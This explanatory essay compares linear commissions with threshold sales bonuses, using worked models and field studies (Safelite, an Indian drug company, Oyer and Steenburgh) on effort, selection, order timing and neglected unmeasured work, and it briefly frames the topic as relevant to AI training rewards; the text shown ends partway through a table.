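# Threshold Bonuses versus Linear Pay, and What They Predict for Rewards in AI Training

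## Linear pay, threshold bonuses and caps

Performance pay is pay that depends on what a worker produces and not only on the hours worked. Firms use it mainly because effort is hard to see. A sales manager knows which orders came in this quarter but not how many calls a seller skipped, and the orders depend partly on luck, such as how rich the seller's territory is or whether a customer's budget comes through. On a flat salary, a seller who eases off loses little as long as bad luck could explain her results. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and personnel economists, who study pay and careers inside firms, have worked on it for decades. Tying the seller's pay to her output gives her a reason to work even when nobody is watching.

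A firm that pays for output can pay for every unit or pay a lump sum once the worker hits a target. The two schemes can cost the firm the same over a year but give the worker very different incentives on a particular day. People who train AI agents face a similar choice when they decide how to convert a score into reward, the number that a training process uses to adjust an agent's behaviour.

### The shapes of pay

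Picture a graph with output in some fixed period along the bottom and pay up the side.

Linear pay rises by the same amount for every unit of output. Factories call it a piece rate, and sales departments call it a commission. Plotted against output, it forms a straight line whose slope is the rate. Adding a salary raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope.

A threshold bonus is a lump sum that the firm pays if output in the period reaches a set level, called the quota. Output beyond the quota earns nothing more. A graph of pay against output is therefore flat below the quota, jumps there, and is flat again above it.

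An accelerating commission pays a higher rate as output in the period grows, such as 5% on the first $100,000 of sales and 8% on everything after that. The graph of pay against output gets steeper each time the rate rises.

A cap is an output level above which pay stops rising, however pay varies below it. A threshold bonus has a built-in cap at the quota, because output beyond the quota doesn't increase the bonus.

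Quotas also appear in plans that pay by the unit. In their study of sales pay at a drug company, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) use "commission" for a plan that pays nothing extra below the quota and a fixed rate on each sale above it. Pay under this plan starts to rise at the quota but doesn't jump there. The important difference is therefore between a jump and a slope, and a plan with a quota can have either or both.

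Nearly all large American companies used sales quotas in the 1990s. Kishore and colleagues cite a Fortune 500 survey, published by Joseph and Kalwani in 1998, in which 95% of firms had sales pay plans with a quota. Joseph and Kalwani also found that 72% of firms paid lump-sum bonuses and 58% paid commissions. *2021 Sales Compensation Programs and Practices* (2021), a June 2021 survey by WorldatWork, an association of pay professionals, reports a lower figure for quotas. It received 472 responses from organisations of all sizes, and 72% of those who answered the question about quotas said their front-line sellers had to meet one as part of their pay plan.

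In the 2021 survey, 56% of respondents also reported a cap on the results that count or on the payout, up from 35% the year before, and 36% reported a pay rate that falls once a seller gets far enough past quota. About six in ten required a minimum result before any incentive pay began. WorldatWork attributes the rise in caps to firms tightening their financial controls as the economy recovered from the pandemic. That may be right, but a 21-point rise in one year is large for a pay practice, and a different mix of respondents could account for some of it.

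### The marginal incentive

The marginal incentive is the extra expected pay from one more unit of output at a given moment. Under linear pay, it equals the rate. A 5% commission on a $1,000 order pays $50 whether the order comes in the first or last week of the quarter, and regardless of how much the salesperson has already sold.

Under a threshold bonus it depends on where the seller stands:

marginal incentive = bonus × (chance of reaching the quota with the extra unit − chance without it)

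Suppose a seller gets a $1,000 bonus for meeting a quota. If the next order would raise the seller's chance of meeting it from 60% to 90%, that order adds $300 to the bonus on average. The order adds nothing to the bonus of a seller who has already met the quota, or of one too far behind to meet it even with the order. Which position a seller is in depends on past output, which is partly luck.

### Three months with one possible sale in each

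Suppose a seller can make at most one sale a month for three months. Each month she chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also her probability of making a sale that month. Effort costs her e²/2, so each additional bit costs more than the last. The firm pays her a bonus of 0.8 if she makes at least two sales in the quarter and nothing otherwise. Any salary is fixed, so it doesn't affect her choices. She is risk-neutral, so she maximizes her expected pay minus the cost of her effort.

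If a sale is worth v to her, she picks e to maximize v·e − e²/2. The best choice is e = v, which leaves her v²/2 better off than doing nothing. Solving the problem now only requires finding v at each point, working backward from the end.

If she starts month three with one sale, a second earns her the bonus, so that sale is worth 0.8 and her effort is 0.8. If she already has two sales, she has earned the bonus and a third sale adds nothing. If she has none, she can no longer reach the quota. In these last two cases, her effort is zero.

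**Month two.** If she made a sale in month one, a second sale now secures the full 0.8. Without it, she enters month three one sale short, a position worth 0.8²/2 = 0.32 to her. The sale is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, so her effort is 0.48. If she made no sale in month one, she can't earn the bonus without a sale in month two. A sale puts her in the position worth 0.32, so her effort is 0.32.

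Entering month two with a sale is worth 0.32 + 0.48²/2 = 0.4352, and entering it without one is worth 0.32²/2 = 0.0512. Her effort in month one equals the difference, 0.384.

Before the last month, the value of a sale to her differs somewhat from the marginal incentive. Going from one sale to two in month two is worth 0.48 to her, but only 0.16 of that is higher expected pay, which rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The other 0.32 is effort she no longer has to spend in month three. Sellers on a quota work early partly so that they can work less later.

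With a commission of c per sale, her effort is c in every month, whatever has happened so far, and her expected pay over the quarter is 3c². Under the bonus she collects 0.8 with a probability of about 0.502, so her expected pay is about 0.401. A commission of about 0.366 per sale has the same expected cost to the firm and produces about 1.10 expected sales, compared with 1.08 under the bonus (0.384 in month one, 0.381 in month two and 0.317 in month three).

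So the bonus does a little over 1% worse than linear pay, a surprisingly small gap given that most sellers do nothing in month three. About 42% of them enter that month with no sales and 18% with two, and only the remaining 40% have a reason to work.

The seller bears the waste from uneven effort. The cost of effort rises with its square, so working at 0.8 one month and 0 the next costs her 0.32, while working at 0.4 in both months costs 0.16 and yields the same expected sales. Over the quarter, her effort costs her about 0.276 under the bonus and 0.201 under the commission. Her expected pay is the same under both, so she comes out ahead by 0.125 under the bonus and 0.201 under the commission. The firm gets more effort per unit of pay by paying nothing for a lone sale, which almost makes up for how unevenly the effort is spread.

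If the firm can also adjust the salary, the near-tie disappears. If it cuts the salary by about 0.15 and raises the commission to about 0.43, expected pay is again 0.401 and the seller is exactly as well off as under the bonus, but expected sales are 1.29, or 19% more.

The near-tie also depends on a well-placed quota. Keeping the bonus at 0.8 and moving the quota gives the following, with the commission in each row chosen to cost the firm the same as the bonus:

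| Sales needed for the bonus | Expected pay | Expected sales, bonus | Expected sales, commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The seller stops as soon as she makes a sale if her quota is one, and hardly starts if it is three, with effort of about 0.05 in month one. To set a quota, the firm has to guess what she can manage. A commission doesn't require that guess, which is an advantage for a firm that knows its territories poorly.

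The bonus and the matching commission also produce different spreads of quarterly sales, which the averages don't show. Under the bonus, about 42% of quarters end with no sales, 8% with one, 50% with two and none with three. Under the commission, the shares are about 26%, 44%, 25% and 5%. A firm that must plan deliveries might care about this difference even if average sales are the same.

Changing the pay for sales above the quota changes the effort of sellers who have already reached it. If the firm adds a commission of 0.3 on any sale past the second, a seller who already has two sales works at an effort level of 0.3 in month three instead of stopping. Conversely, if linear pay is capped at two sales, a seller on commission also stops after the second.

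### Safelite

The standard evidence that pay per unit raises output comes from Safelite Glass Corporation, then the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Until January 1994, Safelite paid its installers by the hour. Over the next year and a half, under new management, it moved them to a piece rate that averaged about $20 per unit of glass installed. It also guaranteed them roughly $11 an hour, and many installers received the guaranteed amount because their piece-rate earnings for the week fell short of it. Pay was therefore flat up to the guarantee and linear above it.

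Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, explains why switching from hourly pay to a piece rate should raise output when workers differ in ability. A firm that pays by the hour sets a minimum standard and dismisses workers who keep missing it. Nobody gains by exceeding the standard, so the best installers produce the same as the average ones. Under a piece rate, each worker continues until the pay for another unit no longer justifies the effort, and more able workers reach that point later. Output should therefore rise mostly among the most able, widening the spread between workers.

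Lazear used 19 months of Safelite's computer records, which showed how many units each of 3,707 installers fitted. Because the company phased the plan in, most of them worked under both kinds of pay during that period. Average output rose 20%, from 2.69 units per eight-hour day on hourly wages to 3.23 on piece rates, and the spread widened. This raw comparison is unreliable because demand for car glass varies with the weather and the miles people drive. With controls for month and year, the gain in the logarithm of output was 0.36. It was 0.20 when Lazear compared each installer's output only with that same installer's output under the other kind of pay.

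The 1996 draft treats these figures as gains of 36% and 20%, but they are about 43% and 22% when converted properly from logarithms. The journal version, which has the same title (Lazear, 2000), puts the increase in output per worker at 44%.

About half of the gain came from the same people installing more glass. Most of the rest came from a change in who was doing the installing, though the draft's evidence for this is more indirect. Turnover rose after the switch, but less among productive installers, as one would expect if the best workers now had more reason to stay. Installers whom Safelite hired after the switch averaged slightly less than earlier hires, 3.00 units a day against 3.17. Even so, Lazear infers that the later hires were better workers, because they had less experience and experience mattered a great deal. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of how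 much experience raises output, which may itself reflect weak workers leaving.

The result does not seem to be a novelty effect, since the gain was larger after a year on the plan than at the start. The company also benefited, because pay per day rose by about 7% overall, far less than output, and the labour cost per unit fell from about $44 to $35.

Safelite was nearly ideal for a piece rate. The company already counted installations for stock control, and bad work showed up quickly as a broken windshield, which the installer responsible had to refit unpaid after buying the replacement glass. Many jobs have neither feature. Lazear claims in the draft that the data "unambiguously" refute the idea that paying for results can lower output, but data from one company can't prove that. Elsewhere he says more carefully that the choice of pay scheme matters, and that firms that stay with hourly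 wages presumably have their reasons, such as the cost of measuring output. The study also doesn't bear directly on bonuses, because the piece rate replaced an hourly wage and not a quota.

### Who applies for the job

Many readers also concluded from Safelite that steeper pay attracts better workers. They reasoned that a skilled worker gains more from a higher rate than an unskilled one does, so raising the rate should increase the share of skilled applicants.

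Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2026), in *Incentives and Selection*, show that this does not follow. In their model, workers have high or low skill, and each applies if the job is worth more to them than their alternative. The firm then gives a screening test, which skilled applicants pass more often, and hires at random from those who pass. Raising the incentives increases the share of skilled people among those hired if and only if skilled applications grow by a larger percentage than unskilled ones. That depends both on how much each group gains from the new pay and on how many people in each group were already close to applying.

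An invented example shows how it can go wrong. Suppose pay is purely linear, and the job is worth 4 to a skilled worker and 2 to an unskilled one. In both groups, the value of people's alternatives is spread evenly between 1 and 11, so 30% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled apply. If the firm raises its pay rate by about 5%, enough to make the job worth 10% more to everyone, the job is now worth 4.4 to the skilled and 2.2 to the unskilled. The skilled gain twice as much, but the share of them who apply rises from 30% to 34%, an increase of about 13%, while the share of the unskilled who apply rises from 10% to 12%, an increase of 20%. With equal numbers in each group, the skilled share of applicants falls from 75% to 74%.

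Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* (2025), an account of the research for managers, describes the same effect in a department store. When the store raises its commission from 5% to 7%, weak sellers respond in greater proportion than strong ones. Strong sellers tend to have good jobs elsewhere, and two extra percentage points may not sway many of them.

Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that for any change that raises the payoffs of both groups, there is some pattern of alternatives under which selection gets worse. The proof does not establish how often real labour markets fit such a pattern. In the model, selection has improved if the share of applicants who pass the screening test rises after the change, so a firm can check for improvement without knowing anything about applicants' alternatives.

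Safelite's pay design may explain why selection went well there. In Lazear's model, the guarantee left the weakest installers with about the same deal as before, so it attracted no more of them, while the piece rate made the job more attractive to the best. Lazear acknowledges in a footnote to the 1996 draft that if every worker had preferred the piece rate, people of very low ability might have joined and lowered the average.

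Guiteras and Jack, in *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, studied casual labourers in rural Malawi. Each worker revealed the lowest piece rate they would accept, and the rate on offer was then drawn at random. Comparing workers who had the same minimum but received different rates isolates the effect of pay on effort, while comparing workers with different minimums shows whom a higher rate attracts. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers, and among men the average recruit at higher rates was less productive. Of the two gains at Safelite, harder work therefore seems more likely than better selection to occur elsewhere.

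## Replacing bonuses with commissions at a drug company

In *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, Kishore and colleagues compared a bonus directly with a commission, which the Safelite study could not do. They persuaded a large drug company to replace its quarterly bonus with a commission and compared its sellers' behavior before and after the change.

John, one of the study's four authors, says in *Commissions Trump Bonuses in Driving Sales*, an account for managers, that the company was Indian. The study follows one of the company's sales forces, which sold drugs for a single short-term ailment, across 458 territories from April 2007 to March 2010. It uses more than 14,000 monthly sales records. For the first 18 months, the company paid each seller a salary, plus a lump sum if the territory's sales for the quarter reached its quota. From October 2008, it paid a salary plus a commission on sales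 above a lower quota. Most territories (268) had one seller. In the other 190, sellers had separate lists of customers but split the territory's incentive pay equally.

### Matching the two plans

The old bonus came to about 2.5% of a territory's quota. For the new plan, the company first set each quota as if the bonus were continuing, then paid a commission of 8.33% on sales above 70% of that quota. A territory that sells exactly its old quota earns the commission on the last 30% of its sales, which comes to 2.5% of the quota, the same as the bonus. The paper therefore calls the plans equivalent.

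At other sales levels, pay can differ. With an old quota of 100, the plans pay:

| Sales | Bonus plan | Commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 120 | 2.50 | 4.17 |

The commission pays at least as much as the bonus whatever the territory sells, and it cost the company more in practice. Average incentive pay per seller rose from 0.14 to 0.34 a quarter, in units scaled to hide the company's identity. Revenue per seller rose from 26.23 to 28.87 in the same units, so incentive pay went from about 0.5% of revenue to 1.2%. The extra revenue was about 13 times the extra pay, so the switch probably paid for itself if it caused most of the increase in revenue. But the study can't support John's claim that a company will get higher sales from commissions "for the same payout", because the payout more than doubled.

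The old quota was also hard to reach. Sellers met it only 14% of the time, and average sales were about three-quarters of the average quota. As the three-month example showed, a bonus does badly against a commission of equal cost when the quota is too high. The paper's defense is that the two plans only need to be equivalent, not the best of their kind. This doesn't fully address the problem of the high quota, because the plans match at a sales level that most territories never reached. A bonus with a lower quota might have raised sales too. Sellers met the commission quota 60% of the time, but some of that improvement comes from lowering the quota.

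### Which sellers should respond

A small model predicts who will work harder under each plan. A seller with ability *a* who puts in effort *e* sells *a* × *e*, and her disutility from that effort is 0.01 × *e*²/2. Sellers' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and luck does not affect sales.

Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 5 for selling 50. A seller with ability *a* needs effort of 50/*a* to reach that target, at a cost to her of 12.5/*a*². The bonus covers this cost if her ability is at least √2.5, or about 1.58. Sellers at or above that level sell exactly 50, and the rest sell nothing.

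Now suppose the firm pays a 12% commission instead. To pay the same 5 on sales of 50, the commission has to start at sales of about 8.33, since 0.12 × (50 − 8.33) = 5. Past that point, one more unit of effort earns a seller 0.12*a* and costs her 0.01*e*, so she picks *e* = 12*a* and sells 12*a*². Her effort then costs her half of what a 12% commission on all her sales would pay. Since the firm pays nothing on the first 8.33, working is worthwhile only if she sells at least twice that, about 16.7, which requires an ability of about 1.18.

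| Ability | Share of sellers | Sales under the bonus | Sales under the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.18 | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.18 to 1.58 | 13% | 0 | 17 to 30 |
| 1.58 to 2.04 | 15% | 50 | 30 to 50 |
| Above 2.04 | 32% | 50 | 50 to 108 |

Sellers just below 1.58 give up under the bonus because 50 is too much for them, but a commission pays them something for selling 20 or 30. The strongest sellers stop at 50 under the bonus and keep going under the commission. Sellers in between push themselves to 50 under the bonus because 49 would earn them nothing, but they sell less under the commission because they can stop earlier and still get paid.

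Average sales across all abilities are 23.6 under the bonus and 33.8 under the commission, a gain of 43%, but average incentive pay also rises from 2.36 to 3.45. If the firm keeps the 12% rate but starts the commission at 20.5, average pay returns to 2.36 and average sales are 27.6, only 17% above the bonus. About 60% of the commission's advantage in this example therefore comes from paying more. Plans that are equivalent in the paper's sense can differ greatly in cost. In the paper's other example, a 40% commission that starts at 37.5 also pays 5 on sales of 50, but it costs the firm about 15 times as much as the bonus.

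Whether anyone in the middle produces less depends on where the commission starts. In the model, a seller who responds to the commission sells at least twice the commission quota, so if that quota is more than half the bonus quota, everyone who responds sells more than the bonus would have required. The company started its commission at 70% of the old quota, so the model predicts no loss in the middle and sales of at least 140% of the old quota from everyone who responds. Actual sales under the commission were much lower, averaging only about 8% above the average commission quota. Real sellers make some sales without much effort and don't know in advance what a month's work will bring. The model is useful for predicting who gains most, but not how much they gain.

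### Sales after the switch

The headline result is that the commission raised monthly sales per seller by about 24%. This comes from a regression that adjusts for the territory, the month, the quota and the number of sellers. (The actual estimate is 0.239 in logarithms, which is a 27% increase.)

That number deserves less confidence than the researchers give it, because no territories stayed on the bonus as a control group. The researchers explain that running two plans side by side would have drawn sellers' attention to the contrast, and that they could not have kept the two groups apart. They rely partly on controls for each month to remove market-wide changes, but these controls can separate a plan's effect from a general rise in sales only if, in some months, part of the sales force is on each plan. Every territory switched in October 2008, so the estimate depends on which months the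 analysis uses as its baseline.

Dropping the month controls gives an estimate of 0.222, which includes any growth in the market. Drug sales in the country had been growing at double-digit rates, and the midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart. Growth of 10% a year would raise sales by about 15% over that time with no change in pay. Demand for these drugs is also seasonal, and the two periods cover different mixes of seasons. The bonus period contains two April-to-September half-years and one October-to-March half-year, while the commission period contains the reverse.

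The simple averages also show a smaller rise, about 10% in quarterly revenue per seller. The regression estimates are higher partly because they hold the quota fixed. Territories with lower quotas tend to sell less, and the company cut quotas as part of the switch, so the regression predicts a fall in sales from the lower quotas. That fall did not happen, and the estimated gain from the commission includes the difference. The estimate is fragile, because leaving the quota out while keeping the month controls more than doubles it, to 0.558.

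A direct measure of the market would help more than month controls. Kishore and colleagues say in their web appendix that adding industry sales leaves the results largely unchanged. But the estimate they report, 0.327, also uses the month controls, so it has the same weakness.

The pattern across sellers is more informative, since growth that lifted everyone by the same percentage would not produce it. The authors estimated the gain at different points in the distribution of sales per seller, which they treat as a measure of ability:

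| Position in the distribution | Estimated gain (logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.415 |
| 25th percentile | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.219 |
| 75th percentile | 0.151 |
| 90th percentile | 0.200 |

The gains were largest at the bottom, as the model predicts if the bonus had led weak sellers to give up. The quota adjustment exaggerates the gap between bottom and top, because sales near the bottom vary more with the quota. But after allowing for the average quota cut of about 18%, using the study's coefficients, gains of about 0.25 remain at the 10th percentile and 0.09 at the 90th. The gains at the bottom come from comparing weak results under one plan with weak results under the other, rather than following the same people. In the study, however, territories that sold well under the bonus mostly sold well under the commission too, with a correlation of 0.74.

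Unlike Safelite, the drug company saw little change in who did the work. Thirty territories had a seller leave or join under the bonus and 36 under the commission, and excluding every territory with turnover doesn't weaken the result. If the commission raised sales, it did so mainly by changing how existing sellers worked.

When four sellers share a territory, each gets only a quarter of the commission on an extra sale, so each has less reason to make it. Managers said this free riding was not a major problem, perhaps because sellers in a territory met regularly and could see who was slacking. But the estimated gain was larger where a seller worked alone (0.210) than in shared territories (0.156). Both estimates are positive, so shared pay doesn't explain the overall result.

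### Moving orders across the end of the quarter

Sales may rise at the end of a quarter because sellers work harder or because they use pull-in, booking a later period's sale early to reach the current quota. Sellers may also use push-out, delaying a sale so that it counts toward the next quota. Pull-in and push-out were easy for these sellers because pharmacies placed many small orders, and a seller could influence when they ordered by offering different credit terms or billing dates.

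The paper uses sales in the month after a quarter ends to distinguish effort from moved orders. If sellers only work harder in the last month of a quarter, sales return to normal afterward. If they pull orders in from the next quarter, sales fall below normal, and if they push orders out into it, sales rise above normal. The paper groups territories by how much of their quota they had sold with one month to go. The changes below are in effect relative to the middle month of a quarter, and are converted from logarithms to percentages.

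| Share of quota sold after two months | Bonus, last month | Bonus, next month | Commission, last month | Commission, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5%* |
| Two-thirds to 100% | +16% | (+3%) | +10% | (0%) |
| One-third to two-thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | (−1%) |
| Less than one-third | −27% | +18% | −17%* | (+8%) |

*Figures in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an asterisk marks weak evidence.*

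Under the bonus, sales fell by about a third in territories that had already met the quota, then rose by about a third the next month. Sales followed the same pattern in territories that had little chance of meeting it. This fits push-out in both cases, because a sale that adds nothing to this quarter's bonus can still count toward the next one. The paper suggests that sellers also eased off, since the drop was larger than the rebound when measured in logarithms.

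Pull-in shows up only in territories that had sold between one-third and two-thirds of their quota. Their sales rose 5% in the first month and dropped 11% in the second. Pull-in can't explain the whole drop, because the drop was larger than the rise. Territories closer to the quota had a bigger rise with no later drop, which suggests extra effort.

Sellers shifted the timing of orders much less under the commission. The model predicted that sellers who had passed their quota would bring orders forward from the next quarter, because they would earn commission on them now and might miss the quota next quarter. Their sales did rise by 32%, but no dip followed, so the rise probably came mostly from extra effort. Sellers may have shifted fewer orders partly because reaching a commission quota doesn't trigger a lump sum. A seller who expects to pass the quota in both quarters earns the same 8.33%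 on an order whichever quarter she books it in.

The evidence on sellers who met the quota early is thin, because they account for only about 2% of the monthly records, or roughly 300 across both plans. The same is true of sellers who were far behind. Still, the reversal from a 34% fall to a 32% rise is hard to explain by market growth, which would have affected every month, not just the last one in a quarter. How easily sellers can move orders probably matters a great deal too, since earlier research found no such shifting at an office-equipment company, where orders were large and slow to negotiate.

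### The work that sales don't show

Higher sales don't show which plan was better for the company, because it wanted more than sales. When pay depends on measured work, employees can neglect valuable work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard account of this multitasking problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argue that teachers will drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't capture. Similarly, a factory worker on a piece rate may produce more by letting quality slip or mistreating shared machines.

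In the main version of their model, how taxing the worker finds her job depends only on the total amount of work she does, not on how she divides it among tasks. If one task pays and the other doesn't, she has no reason to spend any voluntary time on the unpaid one. Raising the pay for the measured task makes her work harder but also diverts her from everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measured task should be. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when output is measured well and workers respond strongly to pay.

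They also point out that a firm can motivate a task by paying for it or by reducing the pay for whatever competes with it. A threshold bonus reduces that competing pay once a worker has met her quota.

The drug company's sellers had two main tasks. They visited doctors for 5 to 20 minutes at a time to explain the drugs and leave free samples. They also visited pharmacies, usually for 25 to 45 minutes, to persuade owners to stock more. A pharmacy order counted toward the seller's sales at once, but persuading a doctor usually didn't. Kishore and colleagues explain in the accepted manuscript that this was because doctors in the country could prescribe just the active ingredient. Even when a doctor named a brand, a pharmacist could substitute an equivalent one.

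In the sales data, a 10% increase in pharmacy visits was associated with about 0.6% more sales in the same month, while doctor visits had no detectable effect. The company still valued doctor visits because it believed they built demand over time. It required sellers to make a minimum of about 7.5 a day and docked part of any incentive pay they had earned if they fell short.

After the switch to commissions, average doctor visits fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day and pharmacy visits rose from 4.9 to 6.7. The differences are sharper when the averages are split by whether the seller had met the quota:

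| | Doctor visits a day | Pharmacy visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, before meeting the quota | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Bonus, after meeting the quota | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Bonus, quota missed | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Commission, before meeting the quota | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Commission, after meeting the quota | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Commission, quota missed | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Under both plans, sellers who eventually met their quota at first made close to the minimum number of doctor visits. After meeting the quota, those on the bonus shifted toward doctors, while those on the commission shifted further toward pharmacies. In a regression on the last month of the quarter, meeting the quota early was associated with about 33% more doctor visits under the bonus and 15% fewer under the commission.

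This is the study's most convincing finding. A growing market might change the overall number of visits, but it wouldn't explain why sellers responded in opposite directions to meeting a quota. The visit counts come from the sellers' own reports, which managers spot-checked with doctors and pharmacies. Sellers probably exaggerated somewhat, but bonus sellers who had met their quota had little reason to report 13 doctor visits when 7.5 was enough.

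In the three-month example, a seller who had met her quota stopped working. The paper's model fixes her working hours and assumes that she does what the company wants when she has nothing to gain from sales. Judging by the visit data, actual behavior seems to have fallen between these two, much closer to the model's assumption. If each visit lasted the midpoint of its usual range, bonus sellers spent about 320 minutes a day on visits before meeting the quota and 280 after. Commission sellers went from about 325 minutes to 380. Bonus sellers who had met the quota thus seem to have spent some of their freed time on doctors and kept the rest for themselves.

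The paper argues that this helps explain why so many firms pay lump-sum bonuses. That may be right, but few sellers at this company ever met the bonus quota. Sellers who missed the quota made most of the doctor visits under the bonus, and they also made more of these visits than anyone on commission. Many of them probably had little hope of a bonus and so lost nothing by visiting doctors. If that was the reason, a plain salary might have protected this unpaid work just as well, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages would suggest. A bonus is better than a salary only if enough sellers work hard to reach the quota and then have time left for unpaid work.

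The study also can't show how much the lost visits were worth. If doctor visits build demand slowly, cutting them by a fifth could reduce sales later, possibly after the 18 months of data on the commission. John therefore recommends bonuses for sellers with other duties, such as customer service, and commissions for those whose job is mostly selling.

Sellers can also neglect some products in favor of others. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* describes another field experiment, in which a firm gave its sellers daily quotas. Weak sellers became less likely to give up late in the month, but sellers concentrated on cheaper items and sold fewer high-margin products, which hurt profits. The cheaper items did lead to fewer returns.

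A company that wants more visits can also pay for them. *Do Activity-Based Incentive Plans Work?* (Rao, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this at a South Asian drug company, which paid its sellers a salary and a monthly bonus based on territory sales. The company added pay based on reported activities, such as the number of doctors and pharmacies visited. It first offered this pay to both sellers and their supervisors, withdrew it from the sellers after six months and later withdrew it from the supervisors too. Sales were about 6% to 9% higher both when the two groups received the pay and when only supervisors did.

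This experiment also lacked a control group, but Rao and colleagues did more to make up for it. They used sales from parts of the company that had not changed their pay to estimate what would have happened without the new incentives. With this method, called synthetic control, they found gains of about 7% to 8%. The gains were larger in territories with more sellers, where the company learns least about each person's work when it splits the credit for sales equally. Paying incentives only to supervisors worked nearly as well as paying them to everyone and cost less, apparently because supervisors who earned more when their sellers made more visits managed those sellers more closely.

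## Do year-end sales spikes come from effort or from moved orders?

The drug company's sellers moved orders across the end of a quarter when the bonus gave them a reason to. If sellers elsewhere do the same, a sales spike at the end of a bonus period is worth little to the company. A company gains from extra effort, but it gains almost nothing when an order arrives in December instead of January, and it may pay a bonus for the earlier order.

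### A rise in the last quarter and a dip in the next

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for the effect of pay plans in manufacturers' revenue. Incentive plans for salespeople and executives usually follow the company's fiscal year, and companies end their fiscal years in different months. If pay causes a sales spike, a company whose year ends in June should have one in the spring quarter, while a rival whose year ends in December should not. Seasonal demand follows the ordinary calendar, so it would affect both companies at the same time.

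Oyer used American data from 1985 to 1992. Apart from the usual seasons, sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, reproduces the estimates for three industries:

| Industry | Last fiscal quarter | Next quarter | Dip as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical supplies | +6.2% | −4.1% | 66% |
| Computers | +5.3% | −6.4% | 121% |
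| Office machines | +4.3% | −4.4% | 102% |

On average the dips are about as large as the rises, as they would be if sellers had pulled orders forward from the new year and sold nothing extra. Later researchers often cite Oyer for the conclusion that bonuses mostly change the timing of orders.

*The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), an earlier draft, proposes a model in which all salespeople can vary their effort over the year but only some can influence when customers buy. The size of the effects varied across industries with the type of product, how firms distributed it and how often salespeople left, which Oyer considers consistent with the model. In many industries prices also fell toward the end of the fiscal year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern.

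A year-end rise in sales followed by an equal dip doesn't show that orders moved, because a seller who works hard in December and rests in January produces the same figures. Many companies also choose to end their fiscal year just after their busy season, as retailers often do in January. A manufacturer that did this would show a rise and a dip even if it paid no bonuses. Comparing companies with different fiscal years removes the effect of seasons they share, but not the effect of a season specific to one company.

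### Using the month after the deadline

Steenburgh had what Oyer lacked, namely the pay plan and each seller's monthly sales. His test, like the one at the drug company, relies on the month after a bonus period ends. Suppose a seller normally sells 100 a month and her quarter ends in March:

| What she does | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Works harder in March | 130 | 100 |
| Pulls in 30 from April | 130 | 70 |
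| Pushes out 30 to April | 70 | 130 |
| Gives up in March | 70 | 100 |

Steenburgh turns this comparison into a formula. If sales differ from normal by *x* in the last month and by *y* in the next, then −*y* is the part of *x* that comes from moved orders, and *x* + *y* is the part that comes from effort.

The test requires data on individual sellers because they have reasons to move orders in different directions. If one seller moves 30 orders from next month into this month while a colleague delays 30 until next month, their combined sales are normal in both months, so company totals don't show that any orders moved.

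The company was a Fortune 500 maker of office equipment, with products ranging from desktop machines that cost less than $1,000 to systems that cost several hundred thousand. Steenburgh studied 2,570 sellers in six sales forces, with 50,106 monthly records from January 1999 to December 2001. About half of their pay was salary. The rest came from a plan with several parts:

- a base commission on every dollar of revenue
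- a lump-sum bonus for meeting the quota in each of the first three quarters
- a larger lump-sum bonus for meeting the annual quota
- an "overachievement" commission on revenue above the annual quota

The last part makes this an accelerating commission as well as a set of threshold bonuses. Promotions and raises also depended partly on the annual quota.

Customers might buy more in December whatever the sellers do, perhaps to use up their budgets. To account for this, Steenburgh looked at sales by about 800 small firms that resold the company's products. These resellers earned a flat commission for all three years, plus a monthly bonus in the third, so they had no reason to bunch sales at the end of a quarter. Their sales were still well above average in December and well below it in January, which suggests that customers' habits explain a good part of the year-end pattern.

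### The answer changes with the data

Steenburgh first averaged sales within each sales force and looked only for changes in December and January. Sales rose about 20% in December and fell 29% in January, though the December estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. As in Oyer's results, the company seemed to gain nothing.

He then also allowed for the quarterly bonuses. The estimated December rise became 77% and the January dip 31%, so the dip was 41% as large as the rise. Sales also rose 28% in March, June and September, with no dip afterward. The first analysis had counted those strong months as ordinary ones, which raised its estimate of a normal month's sales from about $90,000 to $110,000. It therefore understated the December rise and overstated the January dip.

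The same problem could affect quarterly data like Oyer's. Added up by quarter, Steenburgh's monthly estimates put last-quarter sales about 14% above those of the middle quarters and first-quarter sales about 12% below. The dip looks almost as large as the rise, even though the monthly figures imply that sellers moved well under half of the December increase. Oyer's pattern could therefore appear at a company where bonuses mostly raise effort. This doesn't prove that bonuses mostly raised effort in the industries he studied, because other companies' plans may have differed.

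In the final analysis, Steenburgh compared each seller with that seller's own normal month, which averaged about $71,000. He grouped the records by how much of the quota the seller had sold before the last month of the period. The changes are in thousands of dollars:

| Share of quota already sold | Last month | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| **Quarterly quota** | | |
| 100% or more | +38.7* | +11.6 |
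| Two-thirds to 100% | +24.3* | +3.8 |
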